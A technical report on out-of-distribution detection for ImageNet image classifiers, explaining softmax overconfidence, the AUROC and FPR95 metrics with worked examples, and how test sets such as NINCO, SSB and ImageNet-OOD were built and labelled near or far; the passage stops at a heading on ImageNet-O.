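# Near and Far Out-of-Distribution Test Sets for ImageNet Classifiers, and Why Detector Rankings Depend on Them

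## How a classifier can flag images outside its classes

For an image classifier, which sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of flagging pictures that belong to none of those classes. Researchers often study it on ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that include ostriches, electric rays and violins. They add a detector to a classifier trained on those classes, then test the detector on ImageNet photographs mixed with images from a second collection that should contain none of the 1,000 classes. More than a dozen of these second collections are in use. Some contain photographs of plants, some contain textures, and some contain animals that a non-specialist would easily mistake for an ImageNet species. A detector that does best on one collection often does worse than other detectors on another.

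### Why every image gets a class

The last layer of an ImageNet classifier produces 1,000 raw class scores, the logits. A function called softmax turns the logits $z_1,\dots,z_{1000}$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

An ImageNet classifier assigns probabilities that sum to one across its 1,000 classes and outputs the class with the highest probability. It has no "none of these" option, so it gives one of the 1,000 labels to any image, even random static. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, calls this the closed-set assumption, under which a classifier of cats and dogs treats every image as a cat or a dog.

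Softmax can assign a high probability to one class even when an image is unfamiliar. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so $p_k$ depends only on how the logits differ, and one logit can be well above the rest even when all 1,000 classes fit the image badly. The exponential then magnifies the difference. If one logit is 5 above 999 equal ones, its class gets a probability of 13%. A gap of 7 gives 52%, and a gap of 9 gives 89%.

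Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network that classifies handwritten digits, and the probability of the predicted digit averaged 91%. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that this overconfidence is built into networks with ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network computes a piecewise linear function. Far from the training data, its logits change linearly, the gaps between them widen, and confidence is almost always high. The result does not cover vision transformers, described below, because they are not piecewise linear.

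Another reason, unrelated to softmax, is that a classifier is trained only to tell its own classes apart. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cat-dog classifier shown an airplane. If the airplane has a feature that separates cats from dogs, the classifier may confidently label it a cat or a dog, although it looks like neither.

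Flagging images outside a classifier's classes matters most where nobody checks each answer. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, warn that in medicine a confident wrong answer can go unnoticed and harm a patient. For one of their tests, they trained a classifier to name the surgical instrument in frames from videos of gallbladder operations, then showed it frames with instruments it had never learned. It could answer only with an instrument it knew or "No-Instrument", both of which would be wrong. A detector is meant to catch such cases. The system might then ask a human, steer towards a safe state, or decline to answer (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023, *In or Out?*).

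### What counts as out-of-distribution

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein also state the definition that most ImageNet tests assume. An image is OOD if it shows no object from any of the 1,000 classes, not even in the background. Otherwise it is in-distribution (ID), whatever its label in the source collection. For example, a picture labeled "sky" is ID if there is a plane in it, because planes are among the 1,000 classes.

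Test images can differ from training images in two ways. Semantic shift is a change in which classes appear. A photograph of a Denison barb is an example, because ImageNet-1K has no class for that fish. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) found one in ImageNet's own validation set, labeled "electric ray". Covariate shift is a change in how images look or how they were collected that leaves their classes the same. A classifier trained on photographs of dogs faces covariate shift when it receives drawings of dogs.

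Under the object-based definition, the drawing of a dog is still ID. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) instead treats both kinds of shift as things to detect, and its test images for covariate shift include ImageNet-C (ImageNet photographs with added corruptions) and ImageNet-R (ImageNet classes in other styles). In one setting of *OpenOOD v1.5*, a shared benchmark and code library, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) count the same two collections as ID, arguing that a person sorting dogs from cars would not call an altered picture of a dog something new. A detector that does well at flagging altered images will therefore tend to do badly when those images count as ID. When Zhang and colleagues added them to the ID side, most detectors lost more than ten points on AUROC, a measure explained below.

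*ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) describes a third definition, under which an image is ID if the model classifies it correctly and OOD otherwise. This suits someone who mainly wants to avoid errors, but the same image can be ID for one network and OOD for another. The rest of this report uses the object-based definition, which labels each image as ID or OOD in the same way for every network.

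### From a photograph to features and logits

Many of the strongest ImageNet classifiers are vision transformers (ViTs), which *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced. A ViT cuts the image into square patches, typically 16 pixels on a side, so a 224-by-224-pixel image yields 196 patches. It turns each patch into a vector, adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position, and puts one extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. A stack of layers then updates all these vectors. In each layer, an operation called attention updates every vector using a weighted mix of the others, where the weights depend on the vectors themselves, so the network can combine information from a patch of beak and a patch of feathers on the far side of the image.

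After the last layer, the class token holds a summary of the whole image. The numbers in this summary are the features, and the "Base" size of ViT has 768 of them. A single linear layer multiplies the features by a table of weights to produce the 1,000 logits. Some detectors read the features, some read the logits, and some combine the two. The logits are a function of the features, as Li and colleagues point out, so a detector that reads only the logits cannot distinguish an OOD image from an ID image with the same features.

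Training usually has two stages. Dosovitskiy and colleagues pretrained some of their networks on ImageNet-21K, which has about 21,000 classes and 14 million images and contains ImageNet-1K. They then replaced the final layer with one that has an output for each class of the smaller task and continued training on that task's images, which is called fine-tuning. The pretrained network that a detector uses is called its backbone. Several OOD test sets take their images from ImageNet-21K, so a backbone may already have been trained on the classes that the detector should flag. These images still count as OOD because their classes are not among the 1,000 in the final task.

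### A score and a threshold

A detector is a function $s(x)$ that gives each image $x$ a single number, together with a threshold $\tau$. In the convention used here, a higher score means that the image is more likely to be ID:

$$\text{accept } x \text{ as ID if } s(x) \ge \tau, \qquad \text{flag } x \text{ as OOD if } s(x) < \tau$$

The simplest score is the largest softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline. It can be useful even when the probability itself is inaccurate, as with the 91% on random noise, because detection only requires ID images to score higher than OOD images most of the time, and on average they do.

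A higher threshold catches more OOD images but also rejects more ID images. Researchers commonly choose the threshold that accepts 95% of the ID images, which they can find without using any OOD images. For the largest softmax probability, Bitterwolf and colleagues found a threshold of 38% for both a ViT and ResNet-50, an older convolutional network. That detector misses any OOD image for which some class gets 38% or more. The threshold is this low because many ImageNet photographs are hard to classify.

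Most of the detectors compared on ImageNet use the trained network as it is, with no OOD examples in training, because a second classifier trained to separate OOD images from ImageNet does well on the OOD collection it learned from but fails on others. No collection can cover everything outside the 1,000 classes. Valdenegro-Toro advises against training such a classifier unless one knows in advance what kind of OOD data to expect.

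### Two ways to grade a detector

AUROC is the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image. The name refers to an equivalent definition, the area under the curve that plots the share of ID images accepted against the share of OOD images accepted as the threshold moves. Perfect separation gives an AUROC of 100%, and guessing gives 50%. FPR95 is the share of OOD images accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, so lower is better.

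A small invented example shows how each works. Two detectors score the same ten photographs, five ID and five OOD.

| | Scores of the ID photographs | Scores of the OOD photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 9, 8, 7, 6, 1 | 5, 4, 3, 2, 0 |
| Detector B | 9, 6, 5, 4, 3 | 8, 7, 2, 1, 0 |

AUROC is the share of pairs, each made of one ID and one OOD photograph, in which the ID photograph scores higher. Five photographs of each kind make 25 pairs. With detector A, the ID photographs at 9, 8, 7 and 6 each score higher than all five OOD photographs, which gives 20 pairs. The ID photograph at 1 scores higher than only the OOD photograph at 0, so the total is 21 of 25, an AUROC of 84%. With detector B, the ID photograph at 9 scores higher than all five OOD photographs and the other four each score higher than three, for 17 of 25, or 68%.

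FPR95 uses a threshold that accepts at least 95% of the ID photographs. Accepting four of the five would be only 80%, so the threshold must be the lowest ID score, which accepts all five. For detector A that score is 1, and four of the five OOD photographs score at least as high, so FPR95 is 80%. For detector B the threshold is 3, which two OOD photographs pass, so FPR95 is 40%.

So A is better on AUROC and B is better on FPR95. A scores one ID photograph near the bottom, which puts only four of the 25 pairs in the wrong order, but the threshold must fall below nearly all the OOD photographs to accept it. B gets eight pairs wrong because it scores two OOD photographs very highly, yet it scores the other three below every ID photograph. A suits a user who can send one ID photograph in five to a human, since a threshold of 6 accepts the other four and no OOD photographs. If almost every ID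 photograph must be accepted, B is the better choice.

Some researchers treat OOD images as the class to find and reverse the sign of the score. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that this leaves AUROC unchanged, but it can change a measure that depends on a threshold. If the requirement were to flag 95% of the OOD photographs instead, detector A would wrongly flag one of the five ID photographs and detector B would wrongly flag four, so A would now do better on both measures.

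Disagreements this large occur in real results. Rozumnyi and colleagues ran 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a large ViT, using OOD images they had picked out of ImageNet's labelling errors. The KL-Matching detector beat the Energy detector on AUROC, 80.1% to 68.9%, but Energy had the better FPR95, 67.2% against 75.4%.

On the digit reader that averaged 91% confidence on noise, the largest softmax probability still separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 90%. Li and colleagues got a much lower AUROC, 53.7%, when they trained a small network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then tried to flag dogs with a feature-based detector. That is hardly better than guessing, because the network had learned nothing that would separate a dog from a cat.

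### The same detectors on different OOD images

Zhang and colleagues tested detectors on a ResNet-50 classifier with ImageNet-1K as the ID data, and the ranking of two detectors reversed depending on the OOD images used. On OOD sets that closely resemble the training classes (near-OOD), the largest softmax probability had an average AUROC of 76.02%, about five points higher than the 71.10% for a detector based on distances to the nearest training images. On sets that differ plainly from ImageNet (far-OOD), the distance-based detector was about five points higher, at 90.18% compared with 85.23%.

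Rozumnyi and colleagues found the same kind of reversal with a ViT, EVA02-L, and many more test sets. They used the same 48,365 ID photographs each time, and the detector with the lowest FPR95 was ViM on a set of plant photographs, Mahalanobis++ on textures and NNGuide on photographs of places. Each detector's threshold is set from the ID scores alone, so it was the same for every test set, and the change in ranking came only from the OOD images. What makes a set of OOD images favour one detector over another, and how well does a lead on one set predict performance on the images a classifier will receive in use?

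## How photographs are chosen at different distances from ImageNet

Building an OOD test set for ImageNet requires a rule for choosing a few thousand photographs from a nearly unlimited supply. The rule controls how far the photographs are from ImageNet in some respects but not in others. A photograph of a woodland fern may be unusual for a classifier because ImageNet-1K has no class for that fern (semantic shift). It may also be unusual because an amateur botanist took it with a phone from a few centimetres away (covariate shift). A detector gives the image a single score that does not separate the two kinds of shift.

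ImageNet's classes are entries in WordNet, a database that groups English words with the same meaning and arranges the groups in a hierarchy from general to specific. According to Bitterwolf and colleagues, ImageNet's builders searched the web with variations of each entry's keywords, and people then checked that the pictures fitted the entry's definition. Photographs outside ImageNet that were collected the same way should show little covariate shift, but those from elsewhere may show a lot, whatever their class.

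### Taking another collection

The easiest method is to take a collection already sorted into categories and keep the categories that ImageNet-1K lacks. Huang and Li (2021), in *MOS*, built four widely used test sets from existing collections. iNaturalist has 859,000 photographs of more than 5,000 plant and animal species, from which they picked 110 plant species by hand and drew 10,000 images at random. SUN has 397 categories of scenes. Some overlap with ImageNet-1K, so they kept 50 nature-related categories, such as forest and iceberg, and again drew 10,000 images. They did much the same with 50 categories from Places, another scene collection. They used all of the fourth collection, Textures, which has 5,640 pictures of 47 surface patterns.

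A collection made for another purpose can share classes with ImageNet. The patterns in Textures include "bubbly", "honeycombed", "cobwebbed" and "spiralled", and ImageNet-1K has classes for bubbles, honeycombs, spider webs and spirals. In *ViM*, which introduced the detector of that name, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) removed those four patterns, leaving 43 patterns and 5,160 images.

Choosing categories by name controls the topic of a test set but not the other properties of its photographs, such as framing. A picture in Textures is often a close view of a surface with no whole object in it, and a picture in Places is a view of a location. Both differ from a typical ImageNet photograph in subject and framing, so a good score on Textures could come from either difference. Yang and colleagues, who built ImageNet-OOD, also object that iNaturalist, SUN and Textures each cover one narrow domain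 and lack the variety of images that a classifier would encounter in use.

Artifacts in the source images can ruin a test. Zhang and colleagues left resized versions of two collections out of OpenOOD v1.5 because obvious artifacts made detection trivial. A test set can also contain photographs that are in ImageNet, since separate collections can draw on the same web. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) reports that one photograph in the igloo category of Places also appears in ImageNet's validation set, with only small differences in how the two files encode the pixels.

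The images in Species also come from iNaturalist. The dataset has about 700,000 images of 1,316 species, chosen because ImageNet-21K has no class for them. Since ImageNet-21K contains ImageNet-1K, the species should also be outside the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K. However, the largest group in Species is fungi, and ImageNet-1K has a mushroom class, so a picture of an unlisted species may still fit an ImageNet-1K class.

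Wang and colleagues concluded that category names are too unreliable a basis for any OOD set, and that a person has to look at each image. For their own set, OpenImage-O, they started with the 125,436 photographs in the test set of Open Images, which were collected from Flickr without a predefined list of class names or tags. Because it is hard to compare a photograph with 1,000 classes, the labelers saw only the ten classes that an ImageNet classifier ranked highest for it, each with its most similar example image. They marked the photograph as OOD if it belonged to none of the ten, and could also answer "Difficult". At least two people judged each photograph independently, and it stayed in the set only if they agreed that it was OOD. This left 17,632 images, about 14% of the pool.

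Showing labelers ten classes saves work, but it makes the test set depend on the classifier that chose those classes. If the classifier overlooks a small ImageNet object in the background, that object's class may not be among the ten, and nothing prompts the labelers to look for it. The procedure also doesn't control how far the images are from ImageNet. OpenImage-O contains Flickr photographs of anything outside the ImageNet-1K classes, so it mixes close relatives of those classes with unrelated images.

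Wang and colleagues consider that mixture an advantage, because a set with a single theme is easy to "hack" with a detector that happens to suit the theme. As evidence, they ran nine detectors on BiT, a convolutional network, and subtracted the average AUROC from the best for each test set. The gap was 5.61 points on OpenImage-O, 6.06 on iNaturalist, 10.52 on Textures and 14.39 on ImageNet-O, whose builders selected images that fool a classifier.

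The gap is a rough measure because it depends on the network as well as the images. The same subtraction on their ViT results gives 1.79 points on OpenImage-O and 1.17 on iNaturalist. By this measure, the single-theme plant photographs are harder to exploit than the varied Flickr photographs. Textures has a larger gap than either, at 3.07 points, so the results support the argument better for textures than for narrow sets in general.

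### Distance in the class tree

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, wanted to test for unfamiliar classes using photographs that were otherwise as similar as possible to the training images. They took their images from ImageNet-21K-P, a cleaned version of ImageNet-21K with about 11,000 classes, and used WordNet to measure how far each class is from the 1,000 training classes.

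The distance $d(c,k)$ between two classes is the length of the path between them in the WordNet tree. A candidate class $c$ then gets a total over all the training classes:

$$D(c) = \sum_{k=1}^{1000} d(c,k)$$

Vaze and colleagues sorted the candidates by this total and selected two sets of 1,000 classes for the Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB). SSB-hard is close to the training classes, and SSB-easy is distant from them. Each set has 50,000 images. Zhang and colleagues use 980 of the SSB-hard classes, with 49,000 images, in OpenOOD v1.5.

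Adding up the distances has an odd consequence, as a small invented tree shows. Suppose the training classes are beagle, pug and violin, and the two candidates are cat and viola. In the tree, beagle and pug are directly below "dog", dog and cat are below "animal", and violin and viola are below "instrument". Animal and instrument meet at the top.

| Candidate | Steps to beagle | Steps to pug | Steps to violin | Total |
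|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Viola | 5 | 5 | 2 | 12 |

The cat counts as the harder class under this rule because its total is lower, even though people easily tell a cat from a pug and can hardly tell a viola from a violin unless the two are side by side. The total is low for a class that is fairly close to many training classes. It can be high for a class that is almost identical to one training class but far from the rest, although one such lookalike is enough to mislead a classifier. Vaze and colleagues call the sum an approximation.

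The ordering reflects difficulty to some extent. With a ResNet-50, the two methods tested lost 5 to 6 points of AUROC between the easy and the hard classes. Increasing the number of randomly sampled outside classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered AUROC by only about 0.6 points. Choosing harder classes therefore lowered AUROC about ten times as much as adding more classes.

Vaze and colleagues measured resemblance more directly for photographs of birds. Each image in the bird collection they used has labels for 312 visible attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. They graded the unfamiliar species as easy, medium or hard by how many of these attributes each shares with the training species, so a distantly related bird that looks like a training species would count as hard. For ImageNet, they relied on the tree of word meanings, which has no information about how objects look.

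The SSB images come from ImageNet-21K, so they share ImageNet's search-and-check process, and covariate shift should be small. But SSB selects whole classes, and nobody checked the individual images for objects from the training classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected a sample and found such objects even more often in SSB-easy than in SSB-hard, so a long path in WordNet does not guarantee that a photograph contains no ImageNet objects.

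### Checking every photograph by hand

Bitterwolf and colleagues argue that no automatic filter could produce a set that is both difficult and free of ImageNet objects, because the filter would already have to solve the problem that the set is meant to test. They built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") by inspecting every image themselves. It has 5,879 images in 64 classes.

They first chose the 64 classes. Of these, 35 come from Species, 8 from Flickr and other websites, 7 from a collection of food photographs, 4 from Caltech-101 (a general object collection), 4 from a collection of nursing-home objects, 3 from Places, 2 from new iNaturalist downloads and 1 from ImageNet-21K. They consulted WordNet definitions, iNaturalist's taxonomy and Wikipedia to decide whether each candidate was outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

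To count as OOD, a photograph had to show something that fit none of the keywords for any ImageNet class. This test was strict because a class can have several keywords with slightly different meanings. For example, one class has the keywords "orangutan" and "Pongo pygmaeus". The Latin name covers only the Bornean species, but a Sumatran orangutan still fits the keyword "orangutan", so it cannot count as OOD. A northern elephant seal can, because it is not a sea lion. It lacks the external ears that sea lions have, among other differences.

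They then went through the images, with the five classes that a ViT ranked highest for each one shown on screen as a reminder of what to look for. They removed an image if any part of an ImageNet object was visible or if they were in doubt. They also removed images that did not show the named subject, such as the photographs of animal tracks and remains that are common on iNaturalist. They generally trusted iNaturalist's species label for the main subject of a picture, because experts curate those data.

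The procedure is similar to the one for OpenImage-O, with a list of likely classes beside each photograph. The main difference is that Bitterwolf and colleagues made the decisions themselves, after researching each class before they looked at its images. They credit this research for more consistent decisions on doubtful cases.

Hand checking gives NINCO the most direct guarantee that its images are OOD. How close the classes are to ImageNet is a matter of judgement. Bitterwolf and colleagues looked for varied and challenging classes, and several clearly resemble an ImageNet class: the Galápagos fur seal looks like a sea lion, a doughnut like a bagel, and spaghetti bolognese like carbonara. They did not choose classes at random, because there is no list of everything a classifier might be shown. An average over NINCO therefore covers only these 64 classes, more than half of which are species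 photographed for iNaturalist.

Carefully checking images for ImageNet objects cannot rule out covariate shift. Yang and colleagues suspect that NINCO and OpenImage-O contain hidden differences in how their images were collected, which detectors could exploit.

### Staying inside ImageNet's collection process

To keep covariate shift small, Yang and colleagues drew ImageNet-OOD from ImageNet-21K, the source Vaze and colleagues had used for SSB. They removed far more classes before selecting any.

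The 1,000 training classes were removed first, along with every class above or below them in WordNet. A broader class can contain training objects under a different name. For example, pictures labeled "frozen dessert" may show ice cream, which is one of the 1,000 classes.

WordNet's hierarchy lacks some links between classes, so searching it does not find every broader class. It sorts living things both by biological group and by everyday description, and does not always connect the two. For example, "herbivore" should be above "cattle", but WordNet does not link them, so a search for the broader classes of "cattle" misses "herbivore". Yang and colleagues therefore dropped every class below "organism".

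Yang and colleagues also considered how broadly a classifier might interpret its training classes. A network that learns to separate dogs from vehicles may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles, so it is unclear whether a picture of a cat is something new or an unusual example of "animal". They used WordNet to find the common ancestor of every pair of ImageNet-1K classes, then used these ancestors to widen each class as far as possible without merging it with another. They defined out-of-distribution images relative to these wider classes.

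In the last step, which was manual, they spent 20 hours examining the WordNet neighbours of each training class and random samples of images, and chose 637 classes that a person can distinguish from the 1,000 training classes. They excluded "viola" because it is hard to tell from "violin", and "aqualung", a breathing apparatus, because nearly all of its pictures show a scuba diver wearing one, and "scuba diver" is a training class. They spent another six hours removing images that looked mislabeled, which left 31,807, about 50 per class.

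ImageNet-OOD and SSB-hard draw on the same source but select classes with opposite aims. Vaze and colleagues looked for close relatives of the training classes for SSB-hard, while Yang and colleagues removed close relatives from ImageNet-OOD because their status as out-of-distribution was doubtful. The photographs in ImageNet-OOD therefore resemble ImageNet's in style, but their classes are at some distance from the training classes. ImageNet-OOD also contains no organisms, so it cannot show whether a detector would tell a fur seal from a sea lion, a kind of distinction that NINCO tests many times.

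### Using ImageNet's own labelling errors

Rozumnyi and colleagues object that both NINCO and ImageNet-OOD use images from outside the ImageNet-1K collection, which could introduce a covariate shift. This objection is stronger for NINCO, because ImageNet-OOD's images went through the same kind of search and human check as ImageNet-1K's, under other class names. Rozumnyi and colleagues avoided the problem in Fi-ImageNet-1k by looking for OOD images within the ImageNet-1K validation set.

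An earlier project, ReImageNet, had relabeled all 50,000 photographs in that set. Its annotators could not assign 2,597 of them to any of the 1,000 classes. They marked 474 as "no ImageNet-1k class" and the other 2,123 as "uncertain", without suggesting what the pictures might show.

Rozumnyi and colleagues gave their own annotators five kinds of evidence on each photograph:

- a description by GPT-5.4, which could name either an ImageNet class or anything else
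- the results of a reverse image search, which sometimes led to the original web page
- the label that the photograph had in ImageNet
- the ImageNet classes that a vision-language model, a network that matches images with text, ranked closest to it
- the classes to which ReImageNet's annotators had often moved other pictures with the same original label

In the first stage, two annotators who knew the full list of classes independently judged every photograph as ID, OOD or ambiguous. To call a photograph OOD, an annotator had to find no object of any ImageNet class anywhere in it and propose a specific label for what it did show. In the second stage, any verdict on which the two agreed became final. In the third stage, a third annotator joined them to review the disputed photographs together. If the three could not fully agree on a photograph, it counted as ambiguous.

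| ReImageNet's mark | Photographs | OOD | ID | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No ImageNet-1k class" | 474 | 205 (43.2%) | 197 (41.6%) | 72 (15.2%) |
| "Uncertain" | 2,123 | 450 (21.2%) | 765 (36.0%) | 908 (42.8%) |
| Total | 2,597 | 655 (25.2%) | 962 (37.0%) | 980 (37.7%) |

Of the photographs that ReImageNet's annotators had placed outside the 1,000 classes, about as many turned out to be ID as OOD. One annotator's judgment that a photograph fits none of 1,000 classes is weak evidence, which also suggests how much checking the other sets need. Rozumnyi and colleagues kept the 655 OOD photographs as their test set and excluded the 980 ambiguous ones from both sides of the test, leaving 48,365 ID photographs.

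Every image in Fi-ImageNet-1k came from a search for an ImageNet class, and a person accepted it as an example of that class. Of the sets described here, it matches the ID photographs most closely in how the images were collected. Rozumnyi and colleagues say that this guarantees difficult images. It guarantees only that one hurried checker thought each image resembled the class, and the two classes need not be closely related. The annotators flagged 358 of the 655 photographs (54.7%) as close siblings of the original class, such as another breed of dog or a near-identical instrument. The other 297 are more loosely connected to it.

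Labelling errors determine which classes appear, so the method gives little control over the set's contents. The set is also small. Its 655 photographs cover 522 classes, which is too few per class to show where a detector fails. Requiring a confident label also removes the hardest borderline pictures, since an object that three people cannot identify is set aside as ambiguous.

### What near and far mean

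The first version of *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines near-OOD and far-OOD sets by the kind of shift from the ID data. Near-OOD sets have only semantic shift, while far-OOD sets also have obvious covariate shift. With MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, as the ID data, the benchmark counts small pictures of clothing as near-OOD because the background looks similar, and photographs of scenes as far-OOD.

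*Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) similarly defines near sets as having labels and styles similar to the ID data, and far sets as differing in both. It adds a closer category, "adjacent", for OOD images that share as many features as possible with ID images. Its example is one person's face with two expressions, only one of which was a training class. By comparison, even CIFAR-100 is not very near to CIFAR-10, although researchers commonly use these two collections of small object photographs as a near-OOD test.

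For ImageNet-1K, the first OpenOOD placed Textures, MNIST and SVHN in the far group. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and SVHN contains house numbers photographed from the street. The near group contained iNaturalist, OpenImage-O, ImageNet-O and a 10,000-image sample of Species. This grouping fits the definition only loosely, because iNaturalist's plant photographs differ from ImageNet's in source and style and so carry some covariate shift, though much less than MNIST's digits do.

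A year later, in OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues moved iNaturalist and OpenImage-O to the far-OOD group, where Textures remained, and made SSB-hard and NINCO the near-OOD group. The photographs of plants were the same as before, but the benchmark had dropped the digits and added these two harder sets.

The definition of near and far had also changed for ImageNet-1K. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, Zhang and colleagues still grouped test sets by content, with specific objects in the near sets and digits, textures or scenes in the far sets. They found this hard to do for ImageNet-1K's 1,000 diverse classes, so they grouped those test sets by how hard they had been to detect in experiments. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses the same five sets in the same two groups, and also says that the split follows detection difficulty rather than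 strict similarity of meaning.

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so almost any photograph is close to one of them, and a test set that is far from a subset of 50 classes can be near some of the full 1,000. Huang and Li measured how detection changes with the number of classes by training one type of network on random subsets of ImageNet's classes and using the largest softmax probability as the detector. The average FPR95 was 17.34% with 50 training classes and 76.94% with 1,000. Part of the rise may come from the harder classification task, which lowers the network's confidence on ID images as well.

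Grouping test sets by difficulty solves the practical problem but makes one conclusion partly circular. Zhang and colleagues report that near-OOD detection remains harder than far-OOD detection, but on ImageNet-1K, unlike on CIFAR-10, this result follows partly from how they formed the groups.

Difficulty also depends on the detector. With a ResNet-50, Zhang and colleagues' version of the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 89.80% on Textures and 63.67% on iNaturalist, both far sets, and 48.50% on SSB-hard, a near set. The AUROC gap between the two far sets, which an average over the far group would hide, is larger than the gap between iNaturalist and SSB-hard.

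The table lists the sets by selection rule, and the last column gives OpenOOD's label where it assigned one. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* describes SUN, Places, iNaturalist, and Textures as far-OOD. Rozumnyi and colleagues describe their own images as near the boundary of the training classes.

| Set | Source | Size | Selection rule | Usual label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | Wildlife photographs | 10,000 images, 110 species | Plant species missing from ImageNet-1K | Near in OpenOOD v1, far in v1.5 |
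| SUN | Scene photographs | 10,000 images, 50 categories | Nature scenes missing from ImageNet-1K | Far |
| Places | Scene photographs | 10,000 images, 50 categories | Scenes missing from ImageNet-1K | Far |
| Textures | Pictures of surface patterns | 5,640 images, or 5,160 without four patterns | Whole collection, later minus overlapping patterns | Far in both versions |
| Species | iNaturalist | About 700,000 images, 1,316 species | Species missing from ImageNet-21K | Near in v1, not used in v1.5 |
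| OpenImage-O | Flickr, through Open Images | 17,632 images | People compare each image with ten likely classes | Near in v1, far in v1.5 |
| SSB-hard | ImageNet-21K | 50,000 images, 1,000 classes | Small total distance in WordNet | Near in v1.5 |
| SSB-easy | ImageNet-21K | 50,000 images, 1,000 classes | Large total distance in WordNet | "Easy"; not in OpenOOD |
| NINCO | Mostly Species, with food, objects and scenes | 5,879 images, 64 classes | Researchers check every class and image | Near in v1.5 |
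| ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-21K | 31,807 images, 637 classes | Removal of related classes, then a check by hand | "Semantic shift"; no near or far label |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-1K validation set | 655 images, 522 classes | Labelling errors that annotators confirm as OOD | Near |

### Measuring distance with a separate network

Choosing photographs by class meaning depends on a word hierarchy, and choosing them by difficulty depends on the detectors under test. Valdenegro-Toro's definition of near and far avoids both dependencies by using distance from the training set in a network's feature space. This requires choosing a network and a distance measure.

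Yang and colleagues measured distance from ImageNet using a network that had never been trained on it. The network learned its features without labels from PASS, a collection of photographs intended as a replacement for ImageNet. For each out-of-distribution image, they found the closest ImageNet-1K image in these features and recorded the distance. This let them divide a single test set into 100 groups, from closest to most distant, and they found that detection tends to get easier as the distance grows. Their method ranks the images within a set from near to far, whereas OpenOOD gives the whole set one label.

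*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) still gives each set a label but derives it from four measurements. All four use CLIP, a vision-language model that gives images and text comparable features. Two compare the overall distribution of features in the ID and OOD images, one measures the angle between an image and the nearest class average, and one measures the similarity between an image and the names of the ID classes. A clustering algorithm then sorts the sets into groups. Three groups (near, mid and far) fitted best for ID data with small images, and two fitted best for ImageNet.

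The order of the sets was fairly stable across three sizes of CLIP, with rank correlations of at least 0.83 for three of the measurements. The comparison with class names was unstable, so the study never uses it alone. Even with a fixed procedure, a test set's label depends on the collection it is compared with. SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, was labeled mid for the CIFAR collections and far for Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

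Another option is to measure confusion. *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022) uses a measure from Winkens and colleagues, who average the probability that several classifiers give to an ID class when the image is really OOD, and take the logarithm. With $N$ classifiers and an OOD test set $\mathcal{D}$, the value for ID class $k$ is

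$$\mathrm{CLP}_k = \log\left(\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} p^{j}(k\mid x)\right)$$

Confusion is frequent when the value is close to zero and becomes rarer as the value gets more negative. The study sets the boundary between near and far at a magnitude of 6.5. With handwritten digits as ID and pictures of clothing as OOD, the values range from −7.26 to −7.15, which makes the clothing far-OOD. The first version of OpenOOD put the same pair in its near group because their backgrounds are similar.

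*Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* reports the result that is hardest to reconcile with the usual near and far labels. It used 25 validation images from each ImageNet class as a reference gallery of 25,000 and held out the other 25 per class. It then used CLIP features to measure how similar each held-out image was to its closest match in the gallery, along with 5,000 images from each of iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures. At the threshold that accepts 95% of the held-out ImageNet images, between 93.7% and 99.3% of the supposedly far images also passed. By this measure, they are about as close to ImageNet as ImageNet's own photographs are.

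That does not make the images hard to detect with other features. The nearest-neighbour detector that Zhang and colleagues benchmarked uses features from a ResNet-50 trained to classify the 1,000 classes, and it averaged an AUROC of about 90% on a far group that includes iNaturalist and Textures. The two tests use different metrics and some different OOD sets, so their numbers are not directly comparable, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that a photograph of a fern can be far from ImageNet images in one network's features and among them in another's.

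## Images selected or made to deceive a classifier

An OOD test set can also be built from a classifier's mistakes. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-O in *Natural Adversarial Examples* by running a ResNet-50 on photographs from outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes and keeping those it confidently assigned to one of the classes. This selection method is called adversarial filtering. Other researchers generate images instead. Some use an evolutionary algorithm to produce patterns that fool a network, and others use images as simple as plain black rectangles.

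### Building ImageNet-O

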